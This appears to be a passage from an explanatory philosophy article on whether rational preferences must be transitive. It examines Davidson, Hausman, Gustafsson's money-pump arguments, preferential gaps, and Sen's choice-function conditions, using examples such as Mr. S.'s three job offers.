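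The difference matters for a moral view that Muñoz examines. The philosopher John Taurek denied that it is better to save two strangers than to save a third, but he would presumably accept that it is better to save both of the two than only one of them. Muñoz treats saving the third stranger as tied with saving one of the two and also with saving both, and concludes that Taurek must give up transitivity. But saving a second person improves one option without making it better than saving the third stranger, which is how we recognised a gap in the choice between Austin and Boston. If these are gaps rather than ties, Taurek's view conflicts with completeness but not with transitivity.

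### From "better" to "prefer"

Suppose that "better than" is transitive, and that we should prefer one thing to another only if it is better. Then someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must be mistaken in at least one of these preferences. If all three were correct, A would be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. By transitivity, A would then be better than itself, which is impossible.

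This argument fills a gap in Savage's analogy with logic by giving preferences something to aim at, as beliefs aim at truth. If preferences aim at what is better, a cycle of preferences is bad for much the same reason as a contradiction between beliefs, whether or not anyone exploits the cycle.

The milder failures of transitivity are harder to criticise in this way. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, she has never preferred something that wasn't better. Her only failing is that she doesn't prefer A to C. To criticise her for that, we need the stronger rule that she should prefer the better option whenever there is one. The same is true if she has a preferential gap between A and C. The stronger rule is less plausible, especially when the difference is small or she knows little about the options.

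It can also be reasonable to hold views that cannot all be right. An author may believe every statement in her book and also believe, because there are so many, that at least one is false. Many philosophers think she is being reasonable. Whether this also applies to a cycle of preferences depends on its length. If at least one of three preferences must be mistaken, their chances of being mistaken add up to at least 1, so they average at least one in three, and it is hard to be confident in all three once we see this. In a cycle of a hundred preferences, the average need only be one in a hundred, and someone might reasonably trust each one while knowing that they cannot all be right. She would still have a reason to look for the mistake, but the argument would not show that she was unreasonable if she failed to find it.

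### Mere tastes

The argument works best when there is a fact about which option is better. It is less clear what it implies for someone who simply likes strawberry ice cream more than coffee and coffee more than lemon. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Margaret, who prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee on taste alone. A report that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli could change her mind, so even a preference like hers is open to rational criticism. But the report is evidence of a risk to her health, not evidence that she was wrong about which flavour is better.

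Perhaps the better flavour for Margaret is the one she enjoys more. Dorr and colleagues extend their logic to verbs, including "like at least as much", so they would treat "enjoys more than" as transitive too. If she should prefer what she enjoys more, a cycle in her preferences would again guarantee a mistake, and we would not need an objective ranking of ice cream. This is plausible for flavours that she can taste and compare. She can be wrong about how much she will enjoy something, as people often are when they order.

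The argument fails if a flavour is better for her only because she prefers it. Her preferences would then have no independent fact to match. If they formed a cycle, we could conclude that no transitive betterness relation matched them, but not that she was mistaken about what is better for her. Many preferences may be like this, such as a preference for one colour of curtain over another when nothing else depends on the choice. Defending transitivity in these cases requires a reason that comes from preference itself.

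### Davidson's comparison with length

Davidson gives a reason of this kind when he compares preference with length. Suppose we lay three rods, a, b and c, side by side, and a seems longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a. We would suspect that one of the rods had changed length between comparisons, or that our method was faulty, rather than conclude that length is intransitive. If nothing could explain the results away, we would doubt that we were measuring length at all.

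Davidson thought we are in a similar position when we interpret other people. We cannot see their preferences, so we infer them, along with their beliefs, from what they do and say, and try to make sense of the whole. If someone's choices form a cycle, we first ask whether she misunderstood the options or changed her mind. On this view, transitivity is one of the assumptions that let us describe her as having preferences, rather than something we discover by studying preferences identified without it.

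This is convincing for someone whose choices form cycles wherever we look. We could list what she picked from each pair, but it would be hard to say what she was trying to get. Mr. S., by contrast, prefers more money when the rank is the same, and higher rank when the pay is the same. Given this, we understand all three of his preferences among the jobs and his reason for each, and we can predict what he will choose from any two. It would be strange to say that he has no preference between A and C just because of how he ranks each against B.

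Davidson's view therefore faces a difficulty. If a set of attitudes had to be transitive without exception to count as preferences, nobody could have intransitive preferences. At least one of Mr. S.'s preferences would not be real, and there would be nothing to criticise. (Savage's report that one of his preferences seemed to vanish when he looked at the cycle would fit this.) But Davidson and his co-authors had called Mr. S. irrational, which implies that he has all three preferences. If preferences need only be transitive on the whole, Mr. S. meets the condition, and we still need to know what is wrong with his exception.

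Davidson could point out that belief works the same way. We could not attribute beliefs to someone who contradicted herself constantly, yet people do hold some contradictory beliefs, and we rightly criticise them for it. However, our criticism does not depend only on what it takes to have beliefs. It also depends on the fact that contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, which is a problem even if the person's other beliefs are consistent. We would need a comparable reason to criticise an isolated cycle of preferences. The guaranteed mistake about what is better is such a reason, but it may not apply to mere tastes.

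### Preference as an overall ranking

Daniel Hausman's account in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* relies more on what kind of attitude a preference is. He defines preferences, as economists use the word, as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because we always prefer something to something else, and total because they take into account everything the person considers relevant. In everyday speech, we might say that Bonnie prefers going out with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that she prefers to stay at home, because her preference takes the promise into account.

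This definition removes some apparent cycles. The woman in the earlier example, who compared three cars by speed, safety and beauty in turn, may have made only three partial evaluations. We should ask which car she prefers in each pair once she has considered everything, and those answers may be transitive.

But an evaluation can be total without being transitive. The majority rule uses all three of Muñoz's dimensions in every comparison, and Mr. S. considers both rank and pay each time. Hausman also describes Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, putting those she prefers on higher lines and those she is indifferent between on the same line. Anyone who can complete such a list has transitive preferences. Mr. S. can compare any two of his jobs overall, but he cannot put them all on such a list. If we define a preference as a place on a single list, transitivity follows, but we have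 then assumed that his three comparisons are not preferences.

Hausman argues that if preferences are or imply judgements about what is better, Broome's point about comparatives makes transitivity a requirement of rationality. He also appeals to the money pump. He does not rest his defence on the word "total" in his definition of preference, and the definition could not easily provide independent support, because he arrives at it by asking what preferences must be like if economists' standard assumptions, including transitivity, hold at least approximately.

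He also accepts that people have intransitive preferences, and expects that experimenters could find some in everyone, given a long and complicated enough series of choices between pairs. He compares these preferences to miscalculations, which do not show that anything is wrong with the rules of arithmetic. The comparison works for a shopper who loses track of which of many similar phone contracts is cheapest for her, since there is a correct answer that she has missed. It works for Mr. S. only if there is a correct answer about how his three jobs compare, and an account of what preferences are does not settle whether there is one.

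## The money-pump argument, step by step

Someone whose preferences among curtain colours form a cycle could lose money because of it, even if she is not mistaken about which colour is better. Defenders of money-pump arguments take this possible loss as a reason for all preferences, including mere tastes, to be transitive. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement as one that aims to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

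Davidson and colleagues credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring their example. In their story, Mr. S. pays the department head $25 to exchange the assistant professorship for the associate professorship, then another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then points out that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant professorship, and offers to arrange that too. Gustafsson doubts that the story was meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free. He traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 publication by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. Later writers have redesigned the series of offers several times to meet objections.

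### The standard pump

The usual version needs only one payment. Suppose Mr. S. already holds the contract for the full professorship (A). He still prefers A to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. The department head makes him three offers in turn:

1. He can exchange A for C. He prefers C, so he accepts.
2. He can exchange C for B. He prefers B, so he accepts.
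3. He can exchange B for A⁻, which is the full professorship minus a $20 fee. He would rather be a full professor who is $20 poorer than an associate professor, so he accepts.

He ends up with the contract he started with and has lost $20.

Mr. S. could avoid the loss by refusing on principle to pay for anything. But if he really prefers A to B, there should be some amount, perhaps very small, that he would pay to have A instead. The payment can be a small loss of anything he cares about, not only money. A person who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole pennies, might prefer A to B by less than one unit. For her, Gustafsson suggests replacing the fee with a small chance of losing a unit. The exploiter then profits only some of the time but still risks nothing.

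Mr. S. judged each trade as if it were the only one he would make. He might do better by first considering everything he could end up with and aiming for an acceptable result. He can't aim for the best result, because his preferences are cyclic and for each result there is another he prefers. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This rule excludes A⁻, because Mr. S. prefers A to both A⁻ and B, but it allows him to aim for A, B or C. If he aims for B, he accepts the first two trades. But when the department head then offers him A⁻, A is no longer available and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he accepts. Planning therefore does not protect him if he ignores how he will choose later.

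### How foresight stops it

A person who loses money to someone better informed is not necessarily irrational. So to show that something is wrong with Mr. S.'s preferences, we must suppose that he knows about all three offers from the start. He can then use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices and using those predictions to make his current one. The table starts with the last offer and works back.

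| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁻ for B | A⁻ | B | accept |
| B for C | A⁻ | C | refuse |
| C for A | C | A | accept |

If Mr. S. took B, he would go on to pay for A⁻. He prefers C to A, so presumably he also prefers C to A⁻. He therefore refuses B, accepts the assistant professorship and pays the department head nothing, even though his preferences still form a cycle.

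An exploiter can respond to foresight by being persistent, as in Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The department head now repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses, up to a total of three offers. Suppose Mr. S. has accepted C. If he now refuses B, he will get the same offer again as his last and take it, so he will end up with B. If he accepts B now, he will end up with A⁻, which he prefers to B, so he accepts. Similar reasoning shows that if he had refused C at the start, he would have ended up with B. His opening choice is therefore between A⁻ and B, so he accepts C, which leads to A⁻.

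This reasoning requires Mr. S. to trust himself even after he has made a mistake. Suppose he thinks that if he refused B once, he would foolishly refuse it again and be left with C. Then, after accepting C, he would refuse B, because he prefers C to A⁻. His opening choice would therefore be between C (if he accepts the trade) and B (if he refuses it), so he should refuse, and he would end up with B without paying anything. Accepting C at the start would now be irrational, so he distrusts only what he would do after an irrational choice. It is implausible that rationality requires him to expect good sense from himself in those circumstances.

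*A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the foresight objection in another way, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified case.

### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes the need for this self-trust by putting the payment first. Mr. S. holds A throughout, and accepting any offer ends the series. The department head first offers him A⁻, which means paying $20 to end the series immediately. If Mr. S. refuses, the department head offers him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship and his $20.

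Again we start with the last offer.

| Offer for A | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | A | accept |
| B | B | C | accept |
| A⁻ | A⁻ | B | accept |

If he were offered C, he would take it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore get him C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B if offered it. At the start, then, he expects to end up with B if he refuses to pay. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays $20 to keep himself from later trading away the full professorship, which he already has.

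The cycle is essential here. If Mr. S. preferred A to C, he would refuse C. Knowing this, he would also refuse B and A⁻, and so keep A without paying anything.

In this version, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson calls such decision problems "BI-terminating". In these problems, we need only assume that Mr. S. stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at points he could reach without making an irrational choice. The proof has three steps.

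- Suppose that he could reach the offer of C without having chosen irrationally. He would then be rational at that point and would accept C. Foreseeing this when offered B, he would be choosing between B and C, so it would be irrational to refuse B. But he can reach the offer of C only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition.
- Suppose instead that he could reach the offer of B without having chosen irrationally. We have just seen that he cannot go on to refuse B without making an irrational choice somewhere along the way. Since refusing to pay was not irrational, refusing B must be. He would therefore accept B. Foreseeing this at the start, he would be choosing between A⁻ and B, so it would be irrational to refuse to pay. This contradicts the supposition that he reached the offer of B without an irrational choice.
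- It follows that refusing to pay is irrational, and that he should accept A⁻ at once.

The proof never relies on what he would do after a mistake. But in the pump with repeated offers, the recommended first choice leads to further choices, so his doubts about how he will make them can change what he should do.

The method also works for longer cycles. If someone prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, but prefers Aₙ to A₁, the exploiter offers a soured A₁ first and then A₂, A₃ and the rest in order, each in exchange for A₁. She would accept Aₙ at the last offer, so she would accept the option offered before it, and so on back to the first offer, where she accepts the soured A₁ and so makes the payment. If adding a penny to the options does not change her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000. Gustafsson thinks the amount is irrelevant, because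 any payment for what she could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed that Mr. S. can keep his cyclic preferences without paying if, where he can, he avoids any option that might lead to a result he would not have chosen from everything available at the start. He would not have chosen A⁻ when he could have A, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the three-step proof still shows the refusal to be irrational. He also designed a pump that Ahmed's rule does not block. Suppose a draw will give Mr. S. one of the three posts, each with the same probability, and he can pay $20 beforehand to be left alone. If he doesn't pay, then after the draw the department head will offer him, for $40, the post he prefers to the one he has drawn. There is always such a post because his preferences are cyclic, and he will pay the $40 if they are strong enough.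 Refusing to pay $20 therefore means getting a random post and losing $40, so he pays the $20. Ahmed's rule does not help, because Mr. S. would rather have had the draw for free than either of the results he can expect.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists the premises of his argument against cycles. In plain words, they are:

- Separability: whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on what she has already passed up.
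- Limited backward induction: at points she can reach without an irrational choice, a rational agent predicts her later choices and takes them into account.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to knowingly follow a plan that leads to a soured version of what you hold, when you could have kept the original, which you prefer, by turning down every offer.
- Margin: if a rational agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers some slightly soured X to Y.
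- Invulnerability: if certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, then it is irrational to have those preferences in any situation.
- Possibility: someone could actually face this series of offers.

The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout. Mr. S. might escape by changing his mind about C, but Gustafsson would count that as a success for the argument, since Mr. S. would have had to give up his cyclic preferences. Separability rules out another escape, resolute choice, in which Mr. S. decides at the start to keep A and sticks to that plan even when he would prefer to take C.

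Because of the invulnerability premise, it does not matter how likely anyone is to meet such a department head. Gustafsson accepts the premise on the grounds that there is no "rational luck". If two people have the same preferences, we should not call one of them irrational only because an exploiter happens to have found her. The argument therefore does not depend on cyclic preferences tending to make people poorer, and it would be no objection if they sometimes made people richer.

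The premise rules out only exploitation, not every failure to get as much as possible. Suppose someone keeps offering you another dollar, without end. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more, so you must give up a sure gain even if your preferences are faultless. But you need not be exploited, because if rationality required you to accept every offer, you would foresee the fee and refuse the first dollar. So only exploitation can be a sign of irrationality here.

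The possibility premise can also fail when the preferences are about which people exist. Many people have cyclic preferences about three possible populations. They prefer a large population of excellent lives to an enormous one whose members all have lives barely worth living. They prefer the enormous population to a third, which contains the same people, some with excellent lives and the rest with slightly worse lives than in the enormous one. And they prefer this mixed population to the one with only the excellent lives, because it merely adds lives worth living. If each person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that actually produced them, nobody could arrange the offers, because the extra people would have to come into existence in several different ways. Gustafsson rejects this view. He thinks it is no more plausible than the view that each of us could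 die in only one way. Whether other series of offers are possible depends on how we describe the options.

### Failures of transitivity without a cycle

Even if all six premises are true, they establish only acyclicity. Suppose Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. In the Upfront Money Pump, he may refuse C and keep A, so he has no clear reason to accept B, and the argument for paying at the start fails.

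Davidson and colleagues already had an argument for such cases. They thought that someone who regards neighbouring members of a series as equivalent, and so will go from one end to the other in "a series of equal swaps", cannot consistently believe that the first member is better than the last. For example, the coffee drinker who cares only about taste could swap her three-lump cup for a two-lump cup, and that for a one-lump cup, and end up with a cup she likes less. But she is indifferent to both swaps, so nothing requires her to accept them, and if she sees where they lead, she can keep the cup she has.

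A better method is to break the ties with small losses. A⁻ is $20 worse than A, and Mr. S. prefers it to B because he would pay $20 to have A rather than B. He is indifferent between C and A, so he should prefer C to A⁻. He therefore prefers B to C, C to A⁻, and A⁻ to B, and the Upfront Money Pump works on this cycle. With two rounds of souring, the method also covers the coffee drinker, who has two ties and one strict preference.

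The method assumes that if two options are tied, making one slightly worse makes the other preferable. Gustafsson admits that this is itself a special case of transitivity, and a critic may reject it. For example, someone may claim to be indifferent between a trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether or not the Boston trip costs an extra dollar. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so any money pump that works against gaps also works against it.

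In 2010, Gustafsson proposed an extension that uses lotteries and does not assume that small losses break ties. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker will get a cup with the number of lumps shown in the table.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lottery 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lottery 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

She prefers three lumps to one and is indifferent between neighbouring cups. On red, she prefers the cup from Lottery 1 to the cup from Lottery 2, and on blue and green she is indifferent between them. By a dominance principle, she should prefer one lottery to another if its result is at least as good in every case and better in some case with positive probability. So she should prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2. In the same way, she should prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 3 because it gives her a cup she prefers on green, and Lottery 3 to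 Lottery 1 because it gives her a cup she prefers on blue. These preferences form a cycle, and an exploiter can use the Upfront Money Pump on her with lottery tickets instead of cups.

If the three colours are equally likely, however, every lottery gives her the same one-in-three chance of each cup. Someone who thinks only the probabilities of outcomes matter would say she should be indifferent among the lotteries, and would reject dominance in her case. Gustafsson can make the colours unequally likely, since dominance requires only that each has some chance. But someone who rejects dominance when the chances are equal may not trust it when they are unequal.

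Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle and thinks the argument is valid, but argues that it does not cover every case. His milder objection is that the exploiter cannot control what the agent believes. If the coffee drinker is sure that the wheel will not stop on red, even if the exploiter swears that it is fair, she has no reason to prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, and the cycle disappears.

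His deeper objection is that people's preferences can depend on the facts they are uncertain about. He imagines a rock climber choosing which of Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso to climb in a year's time, without knowing how fit she will be. She will find all three climbs equally dull if she is in excellent shape and equally horrible if she is in poor shape. She will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if she is in fair shape, and even then she will be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa. If her fitness decides which climb each lottery gives her, there is only one strict preference to work with, but a cycle among the lotteries needs at least three. Mongin argues that using a coloured wheel instead does not remove the problem, because each colour is compatible with all three states of fitness, and so with different preferences.

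Gustafsson's 2022 version seems better able to answer both objections. The invulnerability premise requires only one possible situation, so he can choose one in which the agent believes that every colour might come up. He also allows each colour to lead to something uncertain, such as climbing Mont Blanc without knowing how fit she is. If the climber ranks these uncertain climbs intransitively, and the colour gives her no evidence about her fitness, she should presumably rank them the same way whichever colour comes up. The three lotteries then form a cycle as before. Mongin's objection is stronger against someone who ignores the climber's uncertainty and treats her ranking of the climbs as if it held however fit she is.

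### Preferential gaps

The remaining agents rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but have a gap between A and C. Gustafsson deals with them by first arguing that rational preferences are complete, which would rule out gaps.

The simplest pump against gaps has two offers. Suppose a traveller holds the free trip to Boston and has a gap between Austin and Boston, whether Boston is free or costs a dollar. Someone offers to swap her Boston trip for Austin, then offers to swap it back for a dollar. She does not prefer Boston to Austin, so it may seem that she can accept the first offer. Once she has Austin, she does not prefer it to Boston for a dollar, so she can accept the second offer too. She would then have paid a dollar for a trip she could have kept for free.

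But nothing requires her to do this. She can keep Austin when offered Boston for a dollar, and then the exploiter will only have swapped one trip for another. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and "non-forcing" if no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing for someone with cyclic preferences. The pump against the traveller is at most non-forcing, because her preferences don't require her to pay.

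Gustafsson goes further and argues that she should not accept Austin in the first place. Taking Austin and then paying to return to Boston is irrational, so if her preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. Paying the dollar is not irrational, because by then the free Boston trip is gone and she has no preference between the trips that are left, so taking Austin must be. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so taking Austin is irrational even if she then keeps it. This conclusion is surprising, because she prefers neither trip to the other. Refusing Austin protects her from the simple pump, but the conclusion that she must refuse it also lets him build a pump that he thinks is forcing.

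In this pump, she again keeps her free Boston trip until she accepts an offer, which ends the series. The offers are, in order, Boston for $1, Boston for $2, Austin for free, and Austin for $1. We must assume her gap is wide enough that these small sums don't affect how she compares the two cities. The table starts with the last offer.

| Offer for the free Boston trip | Possible results if she refuses | Her choice |
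|---|---|---|
| Austin for $1 | free Boston | either |
| Free Austin | free Boston, or Austin for $1 | accept |
| Boston for $2 | free Austin | either |
| Boston for $1 | Boston for $2, or free Austin | accept |

When she is offered Austin for free, refusing might lead her to pay $1 for it later and could not lead to anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson concludes that she should accept as a precaution. The same reasoning applies at the start, when she is offered Boston for $1. Refusing might lead her to pay $2 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Boston for $1, so she should accept, and she pays for the trip she already had.

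This argument is less convincing than the one against cycles. Suppose the traveller always keeps what she has unless she prefers something else, and is certain she always will. She would then refuse every offer and keep her free trip, and it is hard to see what she would need to guard against. Gustafsson replies that breaking this policy later would not be irrational, so she should still take the precaution, however certain she is. His reply depends on separability, since the policy can bind her only if her past decisions affect what she should choose now. Mr. S. has no such policy in the Upfront Money Pump, because he strictly prefers each trade to what he would otherwise get, so he could avoid paying only by acting against a preference.

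If rationality requires completeness, a simpler argument supports the transitivity of strict preference alone. It needs neither lotteries nor the claim that a small loss always breaks a tie. Suppose again that Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The department head offers him A⁻, B, the assistant professorship at $6,020 and the assistant professorship at $6,000, in that order, each in exchange for A. He would be free to accept or refuse the last offer, so if he refused the post at $6,020, he might end up with the same post at $6,000, which is worse. He also could not end up with anything he prefers to the post at $6,020, because he is indifferent between A and C, and adding $20 to C should not make it worse than A. So he would accept the post at $6,020. If he still prefers B to that post, he would accept B, and at the start he would pay $20 to keep A. This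 argument does not apply to the coffee drinker, whose strict preferences are already transitive.

Someone who thinks that rationality permits gaps can still use much of the case for transitivity. Gustafsson points out that the methods based on small losses and on lotteries do not need completeness to defend a weaker conclusion, that a rational agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, does not prefer C to A. This is all that transitivity requires of an agent without gaps, but an agent with gaps could meet this condition and still violate transitivity by having a gap between A and C.

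## The argument from having to choose

Suppose the department head puts the contracts for the full (A), associate (B) and assistant (C) professorships in front of Mr. S. and asks him to sign one, with no trades before or after. Because his preferences form a cycle, he would rather have another job whichever contract he signs. In 2013 Gustafsson argued that this single choice is enough to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, explains that on this view the lost money only illustrates the deeper defect that the preferences cannot lead to a stable choice. Mr. S. might avoid the usual money pump by refusing trades or planning ahead, but this choice involves no trades.

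The argument assumes that preferences are supposed to guide choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The first is that we have preferences about things we can't choose, such as which prize we win in a lottery. The second is that indifference doesn't guide choice either, yet nobody thinks it irrational. A defender can answer the first objection by applying the argument only to options that someone could have to choose between. In reply to the second, indifference leaves a person with several acceptable options, whereas cyclic preferences seem to leave her with none.

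### Choice functions

To work out how much the need to choose requires, economists describe a person's choices with a choice function, ch. For every menu (a non-empty set of options), ch gives the options she would be willing to take from it, and there must be at least one. If ch({A, B}) = {A, B}, she would be content with either.

The economist Amartya Sen studied two consistency conditions on choices from different menus. Let M be a menu and N a larger menu that contains everything in M.

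- Property α: if x is in M and x ∈ ch(N), then x ∈ ch(M). If she would take an option from the larger menu, she would also take it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Property β: if x and y are both in ch(M), then x ∈ ch(N) if and only if y ∈ ch(N). If she would take either of two options from the smaller menu, then she would take both or neither from the larger one.

The Encyclopedia illustrates β with a group of friends who would be happy with either of two restaurants within walking distance. They then discover they have a car and can reach two more. β requires them to find both of the original restaurants still acceptable, or neither. α requires that if they would pick a nearby restaurant with the car, they would also be willing to pick it without the car.

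Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen showed that a choice function defined on all finite menus satisfies α and β if and only if the person always chooses the highest options in some complete and transitive ranking. We define x ≽ y to mean that she would take x from {x, y}. This relation is complete because she must take something from every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and let her choose from {x, y, z}.

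- If she would take z, then by α she would also take z from {y, z}. She would take y from that pair too, so by β she would take y from all three.
- If she would take y, then by α she would also take y from {x, y}. She would take x from that pair too, so by β she would take x from all three.
- She must take something, so in every case she would take x. By α she would then take x from {x, z}, which means that x ≽ z.

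The proof depends on her choice from three options. If Mr. S. only ever chose between two jobs at a time, his cycle would violate neither condition.

### A cycle violates α

Mr. S. takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. Whatever he takes from all three, he violates α:

| Job he takes from all three | Smaller menu containing that job | What he takes from the smaller menu |
|---|---|---|
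| A | A, C | C |
| B | A, B | A |
| C | B, C | B |

It doesn't help if he is willing to take more than one of the jobs, because each of them breaks the condition. Being allowed to turn down all three doesn't help either if he prefers every job to having none, because declining is then a fourth option, and he prefers another to it.

If a person's preferences are acyclic, however, every finite menu contains an option to which she prefers no other. She can start with any option and keep moving to one she prefers. She never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually stop. The need to choose therefore supports acyclicity.

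Some theorists have looked for sensible ways to choose despite a cycle. Hansson, in *Preference-based choice functions*, constructs a rule that is meant to give reasonable results for all preferences, including those with gaps and cycles. The Encyclopedia describes an earlier proposal by Thomas Schwartz, which ignores any preference that is part of a cycle. For Mr. S. it allows all three jobs. But suppose the menu also includes A⁻, the full professorship with a $20 fee. He prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A, so all four options belong to one cycle. The rule therefore lets him pay the fee when he could have the same job for free. The more lenient rule that Gustafsson considered for planning excludes A⁻, but it still lets Mr. S. take a job when he prefers another on the menu, as any rule must.

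### Milder failures violate β

Now suppose that Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. He can choose from all three jobs without difficulty. He should take only A, because he prefers A to B, B to C, and nothing to A. This choice satisfies α, since he would also take A from either pair that contains it. But it violates β, because he would take either A or C if they were the only jobs on offer, but would take only A once the department head adds B.

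The coffee drinker violates β too. She would be willing to take either the one-lump or the two-lump cup if those were the only two. If the three-lump cup were also available, she would still be willing to take the two-lump cup, but not the one-lump cup, because she prefers three lumps to one.

Both of them can always make a choice, so if their preferences are irrational, it must be because β is a requirement of rationality. The natural defence of β is that if two options are equally good, either both should be acceptable choices or neither should, since anything better than one should also be better than the other. However, this assumes that if B ≻ C and C ∼ A, then B ≻ A, which is a case of transitivity. Mr. S. prefers A to B, so he rejects this assumption.

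β also conflicts with many preferential gaps. The traveller with a gap between Austin and Boston would take either the free Austin trip or the Boston trip that costs a dollar. If someone adds a free Boston trip, she would drop the Boston trip that costs a dollar, but she would still be willing to take Austin. She has good reason to drop one and not the other, because only one of them is worse than something else on the menu. Anyone who thinks that such gaps are rational therefore has a reason to reject β as a general requirement, even if they accept transitivity.

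### One ranking for every menu

Hansson derives completeness and transitivity from the role of preferences in guiding choice and the effort of comparing options, but his derivation needs more than the fact that people have to choose. He finds that a single decision requires much less than either condition. If someone knows that she prefers A to each of B, C and D, she can take A without ranking the others, and a cycle among them would do no harm. To derive completeness and transitivity, Hansson also assumes that the same preferences should be able to guide her choice whichever options are removed. If A is withdrawn, a cycle among B, C and D leaves her without a satisfactory choice.

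An example with ten jobs, which make 45 pairs, shows why the effort of comparing matters. If Mr. S.'s preferences are complete and transitive, he can find a best job in nine comparisons by keeping the winner each time. Acyclicity does not guarantee that this method works. In the mild case, he might compare A with C first, find himself indifferent, and discard A. He would then choose B over C and end up with B, even though he prefers A to B.

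This is a practical reason to have transitive preferences, and it is stronger for someone who faces many sets of options and finds comparisons hard. Mr. S. has three jobs to consider and already knows how he ranks each pair, so he would save no effort by changing his preferences.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three costs of intransitive choice. One is that we cannot extend a person's preferences from some pairs to other pairs or to larger menus. Another is that she may become a money pump. The third is that someone else may be able to control what she chooses by setting the order of her comparisons. If Mr. S. discards the loser of each comparison, the department head can get him to take any of the three jobs:

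| First comparison | Winner | Remaining job | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | C |
| B and C | B | A | A |
| A and C | C | B | B |

Bar-Hillel and Margalit call these costs "at least a nuisance" but deny that they are enough to make intransitive choice irrational. They also think the costs largely disappear in some cases. Suppose three runners form a cycle like the one among Blyth's machines, so that someone betting on a two-runner race should back A against B, B against C, and C against A. If she has backed A against B, she will not pay to switch her bet to C, because C isn't running.

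An exploiter might offer to change the race as well as the bet. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.65. If she has bet on A against B, she might pay to replace B with C and move her bet to C, which raises her chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65. She will then pay for no further changes, because no other race would give her a better chance. The third problem remains, because the organiser can still favour a runner by choosing his opponent.

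### From pairs to three

The runners also show that choices from larger menus can be hard to predict even without a cycle. In an example of Blyth's that Bar-Hillel and Margalit report, three runners finish in one of these orders:

| Probability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | A | C |
| 40% | C | A | B |

If these orders also tell us who would win each two-runner race, A beats B 65% of the time, and A and B each beat C 60% of the time. The bettor's choices from pairs are therefore transitive, with A at the top and C at the bottom. But C is the most likely to win a race between all three, so she should back C there. This violates α, since she would not back C against A alone. Her choices are sensible because a bet on C has a different worth when B is also running.

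Levy objects to the single-choice argument on the ground that preferences between pairs need not settle what to choose from three options. Gustafsson had argued that we don't need to know which job Mr. S. would take, because whichever it is, he prefers another. Levy replies that Mr. S. may have those preferences only when choosing between two jobs. He could take A from all three and say that he prefers C to A when they are the only options, but not when B is also available. Levy notes that the argument relies on the weak axiom of revealed preference (equivalent to α and β together), or perhaps only on α. He thinks people often have preferences that depend on what else is available, and that those who don't could still choose in some other way, for example at random.

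Whether this helps Mr. S. depends on what a preference is. If preferring C to A just means being disposed to take C when A is the only alternative, nothing follows about what he should take when B is available too. But he prefers C because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank, and the possibility of becoming an associate professor does not seem to affect that. If he still accepts this reason when he signs for A, he is taking a job he judges worse than another he could have. Choosing at random gets him a contract, but it does not remove this conflict. To use Levy's reply, he needs to explain why adding B changes his view of A and C.

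*Rational choice* defends a more permissive view, on which rationality requires neither α, β, nor transitivity. It defines preferences as dispositions to choose from pairs. Its test of rationality, based on the idea behind Ahmed's reply to the money pump, is that no series of decisions could lead a rational person to a result she would have rejected at the start.

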